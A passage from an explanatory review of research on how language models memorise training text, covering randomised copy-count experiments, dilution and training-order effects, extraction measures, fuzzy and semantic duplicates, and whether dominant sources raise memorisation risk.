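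The effect of copies is also hard to separate from the effect of fame. In another test, Nik Khah checked how well loss distinguishes real sentences from sentences absent from the corpus, most of them made by changing one word of a real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on sentences with 1 to 999 copies, and reached 0.83 only on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. Those lines are common in both corpora, so the comparison between families can't show whether the model knows them from the copies or because they are widely discussed, quoted and imitated.

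### Hubble: copies assigned at random

The way to separate copies from everything else is to choose at random which texts to repeat, and then train a model. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did this at a larger scale than most earlier experiments. They trained eight core models, covering every combination of two sizes (one billion and eight billion parameters), two training lengths (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version is plain web text from DCLM-Baseline. The perturbed version is the same text with extra documents inserted:

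1. Collect passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and test questions.
2. Remove web documents that already contain them, so that the count starts at zero. This removed 7,540 documents.
3. Assign each text at random to 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies.
4. Insert each copy between two ordinary documents, at a random point in training.

The insertions total 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they did not reduce the models' general ability. Wei and colleagues also trained three models, each with only one category of insertions. These behaved like the model trained with all the categories, so the categories probably don't interfere with one another.

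Because chance decided the number of copies, the texts with 256 copies are no easier on average than the texts with none. The next table shows how well loss distinguishes texts with a given number of copies from texts with none, for models trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages come from little-read books on Project Gutenberg, and the biographies describe invented people:

| Copies | Passages, 1B model | Passages, 8B model | Biographies, 1B model | Biographies, 8B model |
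|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single copy leaves almost no trace on average, but 256 copies leave an unmistakable one. The smaller model needs roughly four times as many copies as the larger one to reach the same score. For example, the smaller model scores 0.73 on passages at 64 copies, and the larger model reaches that score at 16. Biographies are detectable with fewer copies than passages, probably because they all follow one template. Their losses therefore vary less to begin with, so a small drop is easier to notice.

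These scores measure whether copies left a trace in the model, which doesn't mean that anyone can extract the text. Wei and colleagues tested extraction by trying to recover personal details from biographies. With the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, an attacker who already had most of a biography could obtain a missing detail nearly 100% of the time at just 16 copies. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse. The model could reproduce a random identification code when prompted with the whole biography preceding it, but not when prompted with the name alone. Different details from the same page can therefore need different prompts, and the number of copies doesn't show which prompt a detail needs.

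A text's fame seems to affect memorisation less than Nik Khah's examples of famous lines might suggest. Wei and colleagues also inserted passages from popular books, using the same numbers of copies as for little-read books. The smaller model memorised both kinds about equally well, and the larger model memorised the popular passages only slightly better. These were ordinary passages, though, so the result may not apply to a novel's opening line.

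### The same number of copies in a larger corpus

The perturbed models saw exactly the same inserted texts whether they trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In nearly all the tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the longer run. What matters is thus not the count alone but also its size relative to the corpus. A text with 16 copies shows the difference:

| | 100 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens |
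|---|---|---|
| Copies | 16 | 16 |
| Copies per trillion tokens | 160 | 32 |
| Average gap between copies | 6.3 billion tokens | 31 billion tokens |
| Parameter updates in each gap | 3,000 | about 14,900 |

The text would need 80 copies in the larger corpus to be as frequent as it is in the smaller one. Two corpus sizes are too few to prove that 80 copies would have exactly the same effect, but the direction of the effect is clear. With the same number of copies in each corpus, the model makes five times as many updates on other text between copies in the larger one.

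This helps explain why Nik Khah found so little below 1,000 copies. OLMo 2 1B trained on about four trillion tokens, eight times as many as the larger Hubble corpus contains. Relative to corpus size, Nik Khah's range of 100 to 999 copies corresponds to about 12 to 125 copies in Hubble. Nik Khah's score for that range was 0.57, while the Hubble model of the same size scores 0.55 on passages at 16 copies and 0.73 at 64. The famous lines correspond to about 150 copies, and their score of 0.83 falls between Hubble's results for 64 and 256. The comparison is rough because Nik Khah tested sentences of 10 to 16 words, while Hubble used passages of 1,000 characters, which give a more reliable average loss. Even so, the two studies conflict much less after adjusting for corpus size than they do on raw counts.

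Hubble is small by commercial standards. Wei and colleagues note that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as their longest run. At that scale, 16 copies amount to about one per trillion tokens, and a text would need 2,400 copies to match the frequency of 16 in the 100-billion-token corpus. But commercial models are also much larger, and larger models memorise after fewer copies. Nobody has run a randomised experiment that shows which effect is stronger at full scale. Dilution doesn't prevent all memorisation, since Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book.

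Wei and colleagues recommend dilution as a safeguard, alongside removing duplicates. Dilution is less useful to a developer who enlarges a corpus by adding web crawls, because new crawls usually bring new copies of the same pages. If the number of copies grows in proportion to the corpus, their frequency doesn't fall.

### Text seen only early in training

Wei and colleagues trained another six models, each with one billion parameters and on 100 billion tokens, and inserted the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The model given the texts only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training. The model given them only in the last quarter memorised more than the model given them throughout.

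Squeezing all the copies into a quarter of training also makes them four times as dense. That might explain why the last-quarter model memorised more than the ordinary one, but not why the first-quarter model forgot, since its copies were equally dense. In versions of the models saved during training, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies kept appearing, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

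A model may retain traces of a training text even after no one can extract the text from it. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, describes a test for whether one model derives from another. The test measures the correlation between the order of the original model's training data and the probabilities that the suspected derivative assigns to the same texts. It works even after a developer has trained the derived model further, so the training order must have a lasting effect on the model.

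An auditor who knows the training schedule should therefore count copies in the final stage separately. The OLMo 2 models that Nik Khah tested finish with a short stage on a different mix of data, which the public index does not cover. Hubble found memorisation to be strongest for text seen at this point in training, yet a search of the main corpus would miss any copies in that mix.

Wei and colleagues ran the timing experiment only on their smaller model. Larger models appear to forget less, so a commercial model might still have a text memorised at the end of training if it saw that text in the first quarter.

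### The training task changes the curve

von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, asked whether the curve depends on what the model is learning to do. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with fill-in-the-middle training, which is common for models that write code. For fill-in-the-middle training, the developer cuts a passage into three parts and moves the middle to the end. The model then learns to produce the middle after reading what comes before and after it.

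The researchers trained two three-billion-parameter models, identical except for this task, on about 103 billion tokens each. About 95% of the data came from FineWeb and the rest from Project Gutenberg books. They divided the book excerpts into 12 groups of 2,810 and exposed the models to each group's excerpts a set number of times, from 1 to 128. They also balanced the groups by how predictable the excerpts were to a model that had not seen them, so that easy text would not distort the comparison. To test memorisation, they gave each model 100 tokens from an excerpt and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 32 exactly. They counted a probability of at least 0.1% as extraction.

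With ordinary training, extraction rose quickly with the number of exposures and then flattened, much like the logarithmic curve of 2022. With fill-in-the-middle training, extraction was low after few exposures but rose roughly linearly, overtaking ordinary training at 128 exposures. This is probably because ordinary training repeats an identical sequence, while fill-in-the-middle training cuts the excerpt at different points each time. The first few exposures would then reinforce each other less, but later ones would still add something new.

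Across all 12 groups, the ordinary model could reproduce 3,279 of the 337,200 tested spans (about 1%), and the fill-in-the-middle model could reproduce 2,230 (about 0.7%). These figures are low partly because the spans came from random positions in long excerpts, and the models remembered the openings much better. A test that always prompts with the start of a document may therefore find far more memorisation than one that starts in the middle.

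An earlier comparison also suggests that the training task affects memorisation. Carlini and colleagues found that a GPT-Neo model completed 53.6% of passages with 100 copies, while a T5 model of similar size perfectly filled in only 3.5%. But the corpora and tests differed too, so this comparison is much less controlled.

### How the measure changes the curve

Even for one model and one set of texts, the number of copies at which memorisation seems to begin depends on the test. In the Hubble model with eight billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, loss was measurably lower for Wikipedia passages with 4 copies than for passages with none. When the test was exact reproduction of a long continuation, there was no difference until 16 copies.

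Some arithmetic explains the delay. Suppose a model gives every token of a 50-token continuation the same probability *q*. It then produces the whole continuation with probability $q^{50}$:

| Probability of each token | Probability of all 50 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.90 | 1 in 194 |
| 0.95 | 1 in 13 |

Raising *q* from 0.80 to 0.90 improves loss modestly but makes the exact text about 360 times as likely. If extra copies raise *q* steadily, loss will fall steadily, but the exact-match rate will stay near zero for a long time and then jump. The same multiplication probably contributes to the steep curve that Kandpal and colleagues found, since they also counted complete sequences.

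The standard greedy test makes the jump even sharper, because it gives only a yes or a no. A near-verbatim version of the probabilistic test adds up the probabilities of all continuations that differ from the original by at most a few tokens. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the *Great Gatsby* passage that Llama 1 13B failed to reproduce in the greedy test. The model's greedy continuation has a probability of 14.8%, barely more than the 14.3% for Fitzgerald's exact words. Adding another close version, at 6.7%, brings the near-verbatim probability to at least 35.8%, two and a half times the probability of an exact copy.

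The near-verbatim figure is hard to calculate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion different continuations are within two substitutions of a given 50-token text. Sampling from the model instead can take about 100,000 attempts per passage to give a reliable estimate. Cooper and colleagues use a shortcut that costs about as much as 20 attempts:

1. Start with the prompt and list the most likely next tokens.
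2. Keep the 20 most likely partial continuations.
3. Extend each of them by its most likely next tokens, and again keep the best 20.
4. After 50 tokens, add up the exact probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have dropped some close versions. Even so, including near-verbatim copies raised the measured share of tested Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B had memorised from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages had no chance of being extracted exactly but an over 85% chance of being extracted near-verbatim.

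Carlini and colleagues had tried a similar search, but they compared only the single most likely continuation with the original, which raised extraction by less than two percentage points on average. Most of the gain therefore comes from counting several close versions rather than from finding a better single answer. Their success rate rose much more when they accepted any output that appeared anywhere in the training data, not just after that prompt. For passages with 100 copies, it rose from 15.8% to 32.6%.

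Changing the measure of memorisation can reverse the ranking of two models. In the experiment by von Arx and Dieudonné, the ordinary model reproduced more spans exactly, but the fill-in-the-middle model scored slightly higher on partial overlap with the original. The fill-in-the-middle model also took more exposures to overtake the ordinary one on longer spans. A 0.1% chance of producing 32 exact tokens requires an average probability of about 81% per token, while 50 tokens require about 87%. The ordinary model made more such confident predictions.

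A statement such as "a model memorises a text after 16 copies" therefore has no fixed meaning unless it also gives the sizes of the model and corpus, the lengths of the prompt and continuation, and the rule for deciding whether the text counts as memorised.

### Why models memorise some rare text

On average, a single copy of a text barely affects whether a model memorises it. But models reproduce some passages that occurred only a few times in training, and an audit that looked only for high counts would miss them. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared such passages with frequent ones in the Pythia models. They call memorising text with more than five copies "recitation" and memorising text with five or fewer "recollection". They excluded code and passages with internal repetition, because a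 model can often complete these by following a pattern.

During training, every batch of data changes the model's parameters a little. Eichin and colleagues calculated whether each change pushed the model towards a passage, making it more probable, or away from it. They express this as an alignment between −1 and 1. For each kind of passage, they looked separately at the push from the passage itself and from the rest of the training data:

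| Kind of passage | Push from the passage itself | Push from other data |
|---|---|---|
| Recited (more than 5 copies) | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Recollected (up to 5 copies) | about 0.25 | Near zero |
| Not memorised | about 0.18 | Near zero |

Other training data keeps overwriting the recited passages, so the model needs more copies to restore them. A few copies can be enough for recollected passages, because these happen to depend on parameter changes that other data mostly leaves alone. The overwriting explanation fits Hubble's timing experiment, in which models forgot even heavily repeated text once the copies stopped.

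The absence of interference can't be the whole explanation, because the passages that the model failed to memorise weren't subject to it either. A recollected passage also has a stronger effect on the model's prediction of that passage, but the study doesn't establish why. The comparison has a selection problem too, because a rare passage that other data had overwritten would not have been memorised, so it could not have been in the recollected group.

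The evidence is fairly thin in other ways. Each group has only 32 passages per model, and the largest model has 6.9 billion parameters. Eichin and colleagues added the passages to simulated updates at saved points in training instead of tracing their real occurrences. They also had to leave out part of the optimiser's calculation because Pythia's developers did not publish the optimiser's internal state. They could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had listed as memorised, even with the same models and 32-token test. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of tiny numerical differences between machines. This is another reason to use a near-verbatim test.

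Simpler explanations probably account for many of the rare texts that models memorise. Carlini and colleagues looked at infrequent passages that their largest model had memorised and found that most were easy to complete. Other rare texts may have appeared too late in training for the model to forget them. A corpus also contains so many rare texts that a model can memorise many of them even if the chance for each is tiny. If a model memorised only one in 100,000 of the texts with a single copy, it would memorise 10,000 from a corpus with a billion such texts.

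Finally, the text may never have been rare. Exact counts miss any copy with a different line break or style of quotation mark, as Nik Khah found when looking up passages from the six novels. Both corpora certainly contain many copies of these books, but a search for a whole 140-word paragraph typically returned no matches. A passage with five exact copies may have dozens more that differ only in punctuation.

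## Do altered copies and paraphrases count as repetition?

Exact counts miss altered copies. How much this matters depends on how much a model learns about a passage from slightly different versions of it. In the experiments so far, fuzzy duplicates (copies with some tokens replaced, inserted or moved) add a great deal to a model's memory of a passage, while paraphrases, a kind of semantic duplicate, add much less.

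### What an altered copy is worth

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact one. They used invented passages, so that the models could not have seen them before:

1. Have Llama 2 7B write 200 passages of exactly 100 tokens, and choose half of them at random.
2. Make nine altered copies of each chosen passage.
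3. Insert the original and its nine altered copies at random places in a public-domain book. The 100 books contain 8.8 million tokens.
4. Take a model that has already finished pretraining and train it on the books, once through.
5. Use membership inference to test how well the model's loss distinguishes the inserted passages from the ones left out, on the usual scale from 0.5 to 1.

They then repeated the experiment with between one and ten exact copies of each passage, which gave them a scale for reading the first result. In one run with GPT-Neo 1.3B, they replaced 10 of the 100 tokens in each altered copy. The original and its nine altered copies were together as easy to detect as 6.36 exact copies. If $\nu$ is this equivalent number, the exact-duplicate equivalent of one altered copy is

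$$\rho = \frac{\nu - 1}{10 - 1}$$

Subtracting 1 accounts for the original, which is always present. In this run, $\rho$ is 5.36/9, or about 0.60. It would be 1 if an altered copy had as much effect as an exact one, and 0 if it had no effect.

The averages over five runs with GPT-Neo 1.3B fall steadily as more tokens change:

| Tokens replaced, out of 100 | Detection score | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
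| 0 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.956 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and Llama 3.2 1B gave similar results. Across the four models, $\rho$ was between 0.60 and 0.65 when 10% of the tokens were replaced, and between 0.13 and 0.19 when half were replaced.

If the effects of altered copies add, ten copies of a passage with 10% of their tokens replaced have the same effect as 10 × 0.65 = 6.5 exact copies. Ten copies with half their tokens replaced have the same effect as 1.9 exact copies. Adding the effects is an assumption, because Shilov and colleagues measured sets of nine altered copies and divided the total effect equally among them. A set of several thousand might behave differently.

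The value of $\rho$ seems to depend much less on the model than memorisation does. GPT-Neo 2.7B memorised the passages far better than the 125-million-parameter version, which scored only 0.61 even with ten exact copies. But $\rho$ was about the same for the 1.3-billion and 2.7-billion versions, and slightly higher for the 125-million version.

The evidence for extraction is weaker than that for detection. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo 1.3B the first 50 tokens of a passage, it reproduced the rest exactly for only 4 of 100 passages, even after training on ten exact copies. So they also scored how closely each continuation resembled the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.06 after one copy and 0.18 after ten exact copies. With nine of the ten copies altered by 10%, it was 0.11, about 40% of the way from 0.06 to 0.18. Altered copies clearly make the continuations more similar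 to the original, but models this small reproduce too little text to show how often altered copies would lead to verbatim quotation.

### Fragments, gaps and word order

Shilov and colleagues call this behaviour mosaic memory, because the model seems to assemble a passage from overlapping fragments. To test whether it connects the fragments or only remembers each one, they cut passages into 20-token pieces and put random tokens in the gaps. With one random token in each gap, $\rho$ was 0.83, and with ten, 0.70. When they scattered the same pieces separately across the training data, it fell to 0.48. The model must therefore have learned something about which piece follows which, despite the random tokens between them. The researchers suspect that its attention mechanism learns to ignore the inserted tokens, but they did not test this.

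Changing the order of the tokens lowers $\rho$ more. When a shuffle reversed the relative order of 10% of the token pairs in a passage, $\rho$ fell to about 0.53.

Fuzzy duplicates can also matter when they share only very short stretches of text with the original. In one test, the researchers deleted 20 evenly spread tokens, leaving no stretch longer than four tokens, and $\rho$ was still 0.38. A search for shared five-token sequences would miss such a copy.

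### Wording matters more than meaning

If models memorised meaning, altered copies of a passage would reinforce it much more when the replacement tokens were plausible, and so could preserve its sense, than when they were random. With 10 tokens replaced, $\rho$ was 0.65 for plausible words and 0.54 for random ones. Increasing the number of plausible replacements from 10 to 15 lowered $\rho$ to 0.52, a slightly larger drop than switching to random words caused.

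The researchers also had three language models paraphrase the passages, and compared the results with copies that contained random replacements:

| Altered copies | Four-token sequences shared with the original | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases by Llama 3 8B | 7.7 | 0.13 |
| Paraphrases by Mistral 7B | 15.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-4o | 29.4 | 0.34 |
| 25 random tokens replaced | 32.8 | 0.29 |
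| 15 random tokens replaced | 52.7 | 0.43 |

A passage with 15 random words in it makes little sense, but it reinforces memorisation of the original more than any of the paraphrases do. Among the paraphrases, $\rho$ rises with the amount of shared wording. Shilov and colleagues conclude that the memory is mostly syntactic, meaning it depends on particular tokens rather than on what the passage means.

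However, shared wording doesn't explain everything in the table. GPT-4o's paraphrases share less wording with the originals than the copies with 25 random replacements do, but they have a higher $\rho$. Shared meaning may account for the difference, or the paraphrases may have kept a few long phrases intact. An effect of meaning is also hard to detect with these invented passages, because a 100-token fragment sampled from Llama 2 may have little meaning for a paraphrase to preserve.

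The Hubble experiments also found that models remember wording. Wei and colleagues inserted one of two paraphrases of a sentence into the training data, and the models preferred the inserted version at a rate above chance.

### Altered copies in SlimPajama

Shilov and colleagues estimated how common fuzzy duplicates are in SlimPajama, a real corpus whose builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. They picked 100 passages, each 100 tokens long with about 1,000 exact copies. They slid a 100-token window over 5% of the corpus, one token at a time, and counted every stretch within a given edit distance of a chosen passage. The scan took 96 hours on 80 processors. They then scaled the counts up to the whole corpus, assuming that copies were spread evenly.

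On average, a passage with 1,000 exact copies also had 3,000 altered copies within an edit distance of 10, and more than 20,000 within a distance of 50. Over 700,000 sequences in SlimPajama occur at least 1,000 times. Altered copies include Wikipedia articles on French communes that use the same template with different names and details, software licences with small differences in formatting, and excerpts from books.

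Real altered copies also seem to count for about as much as artificial ones. The researchers inserted a set of them into the training books and found a $\rho$ of 0.71 for copies within a distance of 10 and 0.32 for those at 41 to 50. If the effects add, the 3,000 closest copies count as about 2,100 exact ones. Together with its 1,000 exact copies, the passage then has the equivalent of 3,100, but an audit that counts only exact copies would find 1,000. Counting the other 17,000 altered copies at 0.32 each would bring the total above 8,000, although nobody has tested whether the effects still add at such numbers.

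An auditor can't rely on exact counts to rank passages by risk, because the undercount varies between passages. Passages with 100 exact copies had ten times as many once the researchers included everything within a distance of 20, while passages with 10,000 exact copies never reached a tenfold increase, even at a distance of 50. Some passages with only one exact copy may have thousands of altered ones, but the researchers can't say how many, because they looked only at passages that were already heavily repeated.

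The usual search for repeated 50-token strings finds some altered copies. It will still find a 100-token passage with one changed token, because at least 50 tokens on one side of the change remain intact. Two changes can prevent a match if they fall about a third and two-thirds of the way through. With ten changes at random positions, the chance that 50 consecutive tokens survive is only 0.65%. Real edits are probably less evenly spread, so the search does better in practice. Even so, Shilov and colleagues estimate that removing 50-token matches would still leave each passage with about 2,500 altered copies within a distance of 20, and 6,000 within 30.

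Comparing whole documents can also miss altered copies. SlimPajama's deduplication searched for documents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, using 13-token shingles. Two 100-token pages that differ in ten randomly chosen tokens share about 20 of their 88 shingles, which gives a similarity of only 0.13.

More altered copies don't always mean a greater risk of harm. In the commune articles, the template repeats while the details differ from page to page. If customer records repeated in the same way, a model might memorise the template without memorising anyone's address. An auditor therefore needs to check which tokens change, as well as how many.

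Altered copies can also defeat a safeguard against memorisation during training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open multilingual models, describes training with Goldfish Loss, which leaves some tokens of each text out of the training objective so that the model can't learn the whole text. Whether a token is left out depends on a hash of the 50 tokens before it, so the same tokens are left out of every exact copy. A small edit changes the hash and can change which tokens are left out, so the model can learn the missing tokens from another version of the text.

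Similarly, a model may still be able to complete a text after every exact copy has been removed from its training data. For *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers found sequences that a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model could complete word for word, then trained a new model on data without those sequences. The new model could still complete a significant fraction of them. Some are boilerplate, such as a standard copyright notice, which a model could learn from altered copies or guess from general patterns. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

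A researcher who needs unseen texts for comparison has to check for altered copies as well as exact ones. Cooper and colleagues treat a near-duplicate of a training sequence as part of the training data, and exclude any candidate passage that has a near-duplicate in the training data.

### Why translations may count for larger models

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, argue that what counts as a duplicate depends on the model. When a model trains on a document, the gradient gives the direction in which each parameter should change to make the document more probable. If two documents have similar gradients, training on the second teaches the model much of what it learned from the first. They tested this as follows:

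1. Take 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated set of educational web pages, and cut them to at most 2,000 tokens.
2. Make altered versions of each one. Three have changes to the surface of the text: random character swaps, missing words, or capitals in every other position. The others are translations into Chinese, French and German.
3. Compute the gradient for each original and each altered version.
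4. Measure the angle between the two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
5. Compare the result with the similarity for pairs of unrelated English documents.

In small models, a document and its translation often had gradients no more similar than those of two unrelated English pages. The language of the text affected the gradients more than its content did. In more capable models, the gradients of translations were consistently closer to those of the originals than the gradients of unrelated pages. The same change occurred as a single model trained, and larger models reached it in fewer steps.

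Larger models also train on larger corpora, where documents with similar content should be more common. To measure how much more common, Kazdan and colleagues embedded all 192 million documents in the corpus, drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million, and found each document's nearest neighbour in its sample. The gap between neighbours, defined as 1 minus their cosine similarity, should shrink as a sample grows because the space becomes more crowded. If *N* documents were spread evenly over a space of *d* dimensions, the gap would be proportional to $N^{-2/d}$. With 20 dimensions, ten times as many documents would reduce the gap by about a fifth.

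The measured gaps followed this kind of curve in the smaller samples but shrank much faster beyond about 10 million documents. A small sample therefore understates semantic duplication, as it does exact duplication. In a corpus of 44 million documents written entirely by language models, this faster shrinking began at a sample size about ten times smaller, so that corpus is probably less varied. The result depends on one embedding model, and documents with close embeddings do not always have the same content.

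### An effective number of documents

Kazdan and colleagues turn these two findings into an estimate of how much a corpus can teach a given model. Suppose each document expresses one of many possible meanings, and a fraction $w_z$ of the documents express meaning *z*. The effective number of distinct meanings is

$$K = \frac{1}{\sum_z w_z^2}$$

which has the same form as the effective number of sources derived from the Herfindahl index. Their second quantity is the share of the variation in gradients that comes from meaning and not from wording. They call it $\rho$ too, but it has nothing to do with the exact-duplicate equivalent, so call it $\alpha$. It is 0 for a model that treats a translation as an unrelated text, and 1 for a model that learns exactly the same from both. A run on *n* documents is then worth about

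$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \alpha\,(n-1)/K}$$

independent documents.

The number of meanings in the corpus, *K*, can be estimated from a sample of *N* documents. If a fraction *q* of them share a meaning with another document in the sample, and no single meaning is very common, *K* is about $(N-1)/(-\ln(1-q))$. For example, if 2% of one million sampled documents share a meaning with another, *K* is about 50 million. For a small model with an $\alpha$ of 0.1, training on 100 million documents from this corpus is then worth 100/(1 + 0.1 × 2), or 83 million independent ones. For a larger model with an $\alpha$ of 0.8, they are worth only 38 million.

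The values of $\alpha$ in this example are invented, and the training experiments do not test the semantic part of the theory. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the resources to train models large enough to recognise semantic duplicates, so they trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on exact repeats instead. Limiting the number of distinct documents did little harm to the smallest models, but the harm grew with model size. This supports the idea that repetition harms larger models more, but it doesn't show that a translation does as much harm as an exact repeat.

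In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues have since measured the harm from exact repeats more precisely. They trained a 344-million-parameter model on data in which repeated documents supplied 10% of the tokens. At the most damaging number of repeats, it did only as well as one trained without repetition using about 67% of the compute.

### Do the two findings conflict?

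One group found that models memorise wording, and the other found that capable models respond to meaning. They measured different but related quantities. After one small training step on an altered copy, the loss on the original falls in proportion to the dot product of the gradients for the two texts. If the gradients are equally long, their cosine similarity is this fall divided by the fall that an exact copy would cause. The cosine similarity is therefore a single-step version of the exact-duplicate equivalent, $\rho$. If translations had the same effect on a model as exact copies, the membership test would detect it.

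The published results are nevertheless compatible. Kazdan and colleagues show that a translation is more similar to the original than an unrelated page is, which could be true even if the similarity is well below 1. Shilov and colleagues found that paraphrases have some effect, with a $\rho$ of up to 0.34. Their models had at most 2.7 billion parameters and were trained on the passages only in a short extra round. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. Measuring $\rho$ for translations in a large model would settle the question, but neither group did this.

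A lower loss also does not guarantee verbatim recall. A model trained on a novel in French may have learned that a character answers a question at a certain point, and so give a higher probability to many of the words in the English version. But it can still predict "answered" or "said" where the English text has "replied", and one wrong word ends an exact match. Semantic duplicates could therefore make training much more redundant without making verbatim extraction much more likely.

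Tests with translated novels fit this distinction. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) machine-translated passages from 20 English novels into six languages, including Yoruba and Tahitian, in which they found no published translations of the books. GPT-4o named the author and title for 69% of the passages. When the researchers hid a character's name, it supplied the right one only 6% of the time. The model recognised books across languages far more often than it recalled this detail of the text. These tests measured recall and don't show how much a translation in the training data would add to memorisation.

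The most direct comparison comes from code, where two programs can do the same thing with entirely different text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B the openings of functions from a later stage of its training and had it complete them. They ran each completed function on about ten inputs and counted it as equivalent if it behaved like the original on at least 80% of them. To account for functions that any good model could write without having seen them, they also tested a version of the model saved before that stage.

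The later model functionally memorised between 1.0% and 3.4% of the functions, depending on the programming language and dataset. It reproduced their behaviour in different wording, while the earlier model did not. In one case, it rebuilt a function with fixed values for particular cities, using a completely different structure. The seven-billion-parameter version reproduced functions this way less often.

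The researchers then counted the duplicates of each Python function in the training data. Here a textual duplicate has a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.4, and a semantic duplicate has a similar embedding but less shared text:

| What the model produced | Average textual duplicates | Average semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 4.8 | 55 |
| The same behaviour in different text | 0.9 | 83 |
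| Neither | 0.2 | 14 |

Functions that the model reproduced nearly word for word also had many semantic duplicates. But when Meeus and colleagues considered both counts together, textual duplicates were the main predictor of copied text, and semantic duplicates of copied behaviour. This correlation held in all five programming languages they tested, but functions with many semantic duplicates may also be easier to write, and the later model had had more general training in coding. Still, the result suggests that an auditor should count the two kinds separately, because they predict different kinds of copying. The distinction also matters for benchmarks, since training data can contain reworded test questions, as *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) describes.

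## Does a dominant source mean a higher risk of memorisation?

Memorisation depends mainly on how many times a model is trained on the same text, which a website's share of the corpus does not measure. Suppose one website supplies 1% of a one-trillion-token corpus, in 10 million different articles of 1,000 tokens each. Another 50,000 websites all carry the same 200-token legal notice. The copies total 10 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. The website supplies a thousand times as much text as the copies of the notice, but in one pass over the corpus the model is trained on each article once and on the notice 50,000 times.

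In the Hubble experiments, models showed almost no memorisation of text that appeared once in 500 billion tokens, but even the smaller model had clearly memorised text that appeared 256 times. Relative to corpus size, the notice is about 100 times as frequent as the text that appeared 256 times. A model would almost certainly memorise the notice, but would probably memorise very few of the articles.

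A source's share depends on three things that a ranking doesn't separate. If a source has *D* distinct texts with an average length of *L* tokens, and each occurs *c* times in a corpus of *N* tokens, then

$$\text{share} = \frac{D \times L \times c}{N}$$

Only *c* is the number of copies. Two websites can have the same share and very different values of *c*:

| Source | Share of corpus | Distinct texts | Copies of each |
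|---|---|---|---|
| Website with no repeated articles | 1% | 10 million | 1 |
| Website whose articles were each collected 20 times | 1% | 500,000 | 20 |
| Legal notice | 0.001% | 1 | 50,000 |

A source's share of the corpus does affect how much of its text a model memorises in total. The first website has 100 million passages of 100 tokens each. If a model memorised one in 100,000 of the passages it saw once, it would memorise about 1,000 from this website. If the website had ten times as many articles, the model would memorise about 10,000 passages, but the risk to any one article would be the same.

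### How a large source could still raise the risk

Page templates are the simplest way for a dominant source to increase memorisation. If all 10 million of its articles have the same footer, that footer appears 10 million times in the training data, whereas a website with 100 pages contributes only 100 copies of its own. In this case a larger source does mean more repetition, but the model memorises the footer rather than the articles. Audits have measured this kind of repetition in whole corpora.

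Repeated crawling can duplicate the articles themselves, because a corpus deduplicated only within each snapshot keeps a copy from every snapshot that contains the article. The audits described earlier counted these copies across whole corpora rather than by website, so they don't show whether large publishers' pages recur more often than other pages.

Developers also repeat text deliberately. The Olmo 3 team repeated its highest-scoring web pages up to seven times, and quality filters seem to favour large publishers. Seven copies in a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is about one copy per trillion tokens, too few to matter much by Hubble's standard. But oversampling multiplies any existing copies, so a page with 40 surviving copies could end up with 280. Developers of open corpora often publish their sampling weights, but the studies described here did not isolate the effect of these weights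 on the memorisation of particular sources.

Finally, other websites republish a publisher's text. A domain ranking doesn't count these copies towards the publisher's share, but the model still learns from them. There is better evidence for this route than for the others, most of it from books and news.

### One collection of books, very different results

Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on file-sharing networks and was used to train several models. Cooper and colleagues drew 100 of its books at random and chose another 100, including bestsellers, obscure academic works and books by authors who were suing Meta. They measured how much of each book 14 models had memorised by running the probabilistic 50-token test on passages starting every 10 characters. A stretch of 50 tokens counts as extractable if the model has at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. A book's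 coverage is the share of its characters that fall in an extractable stretch.

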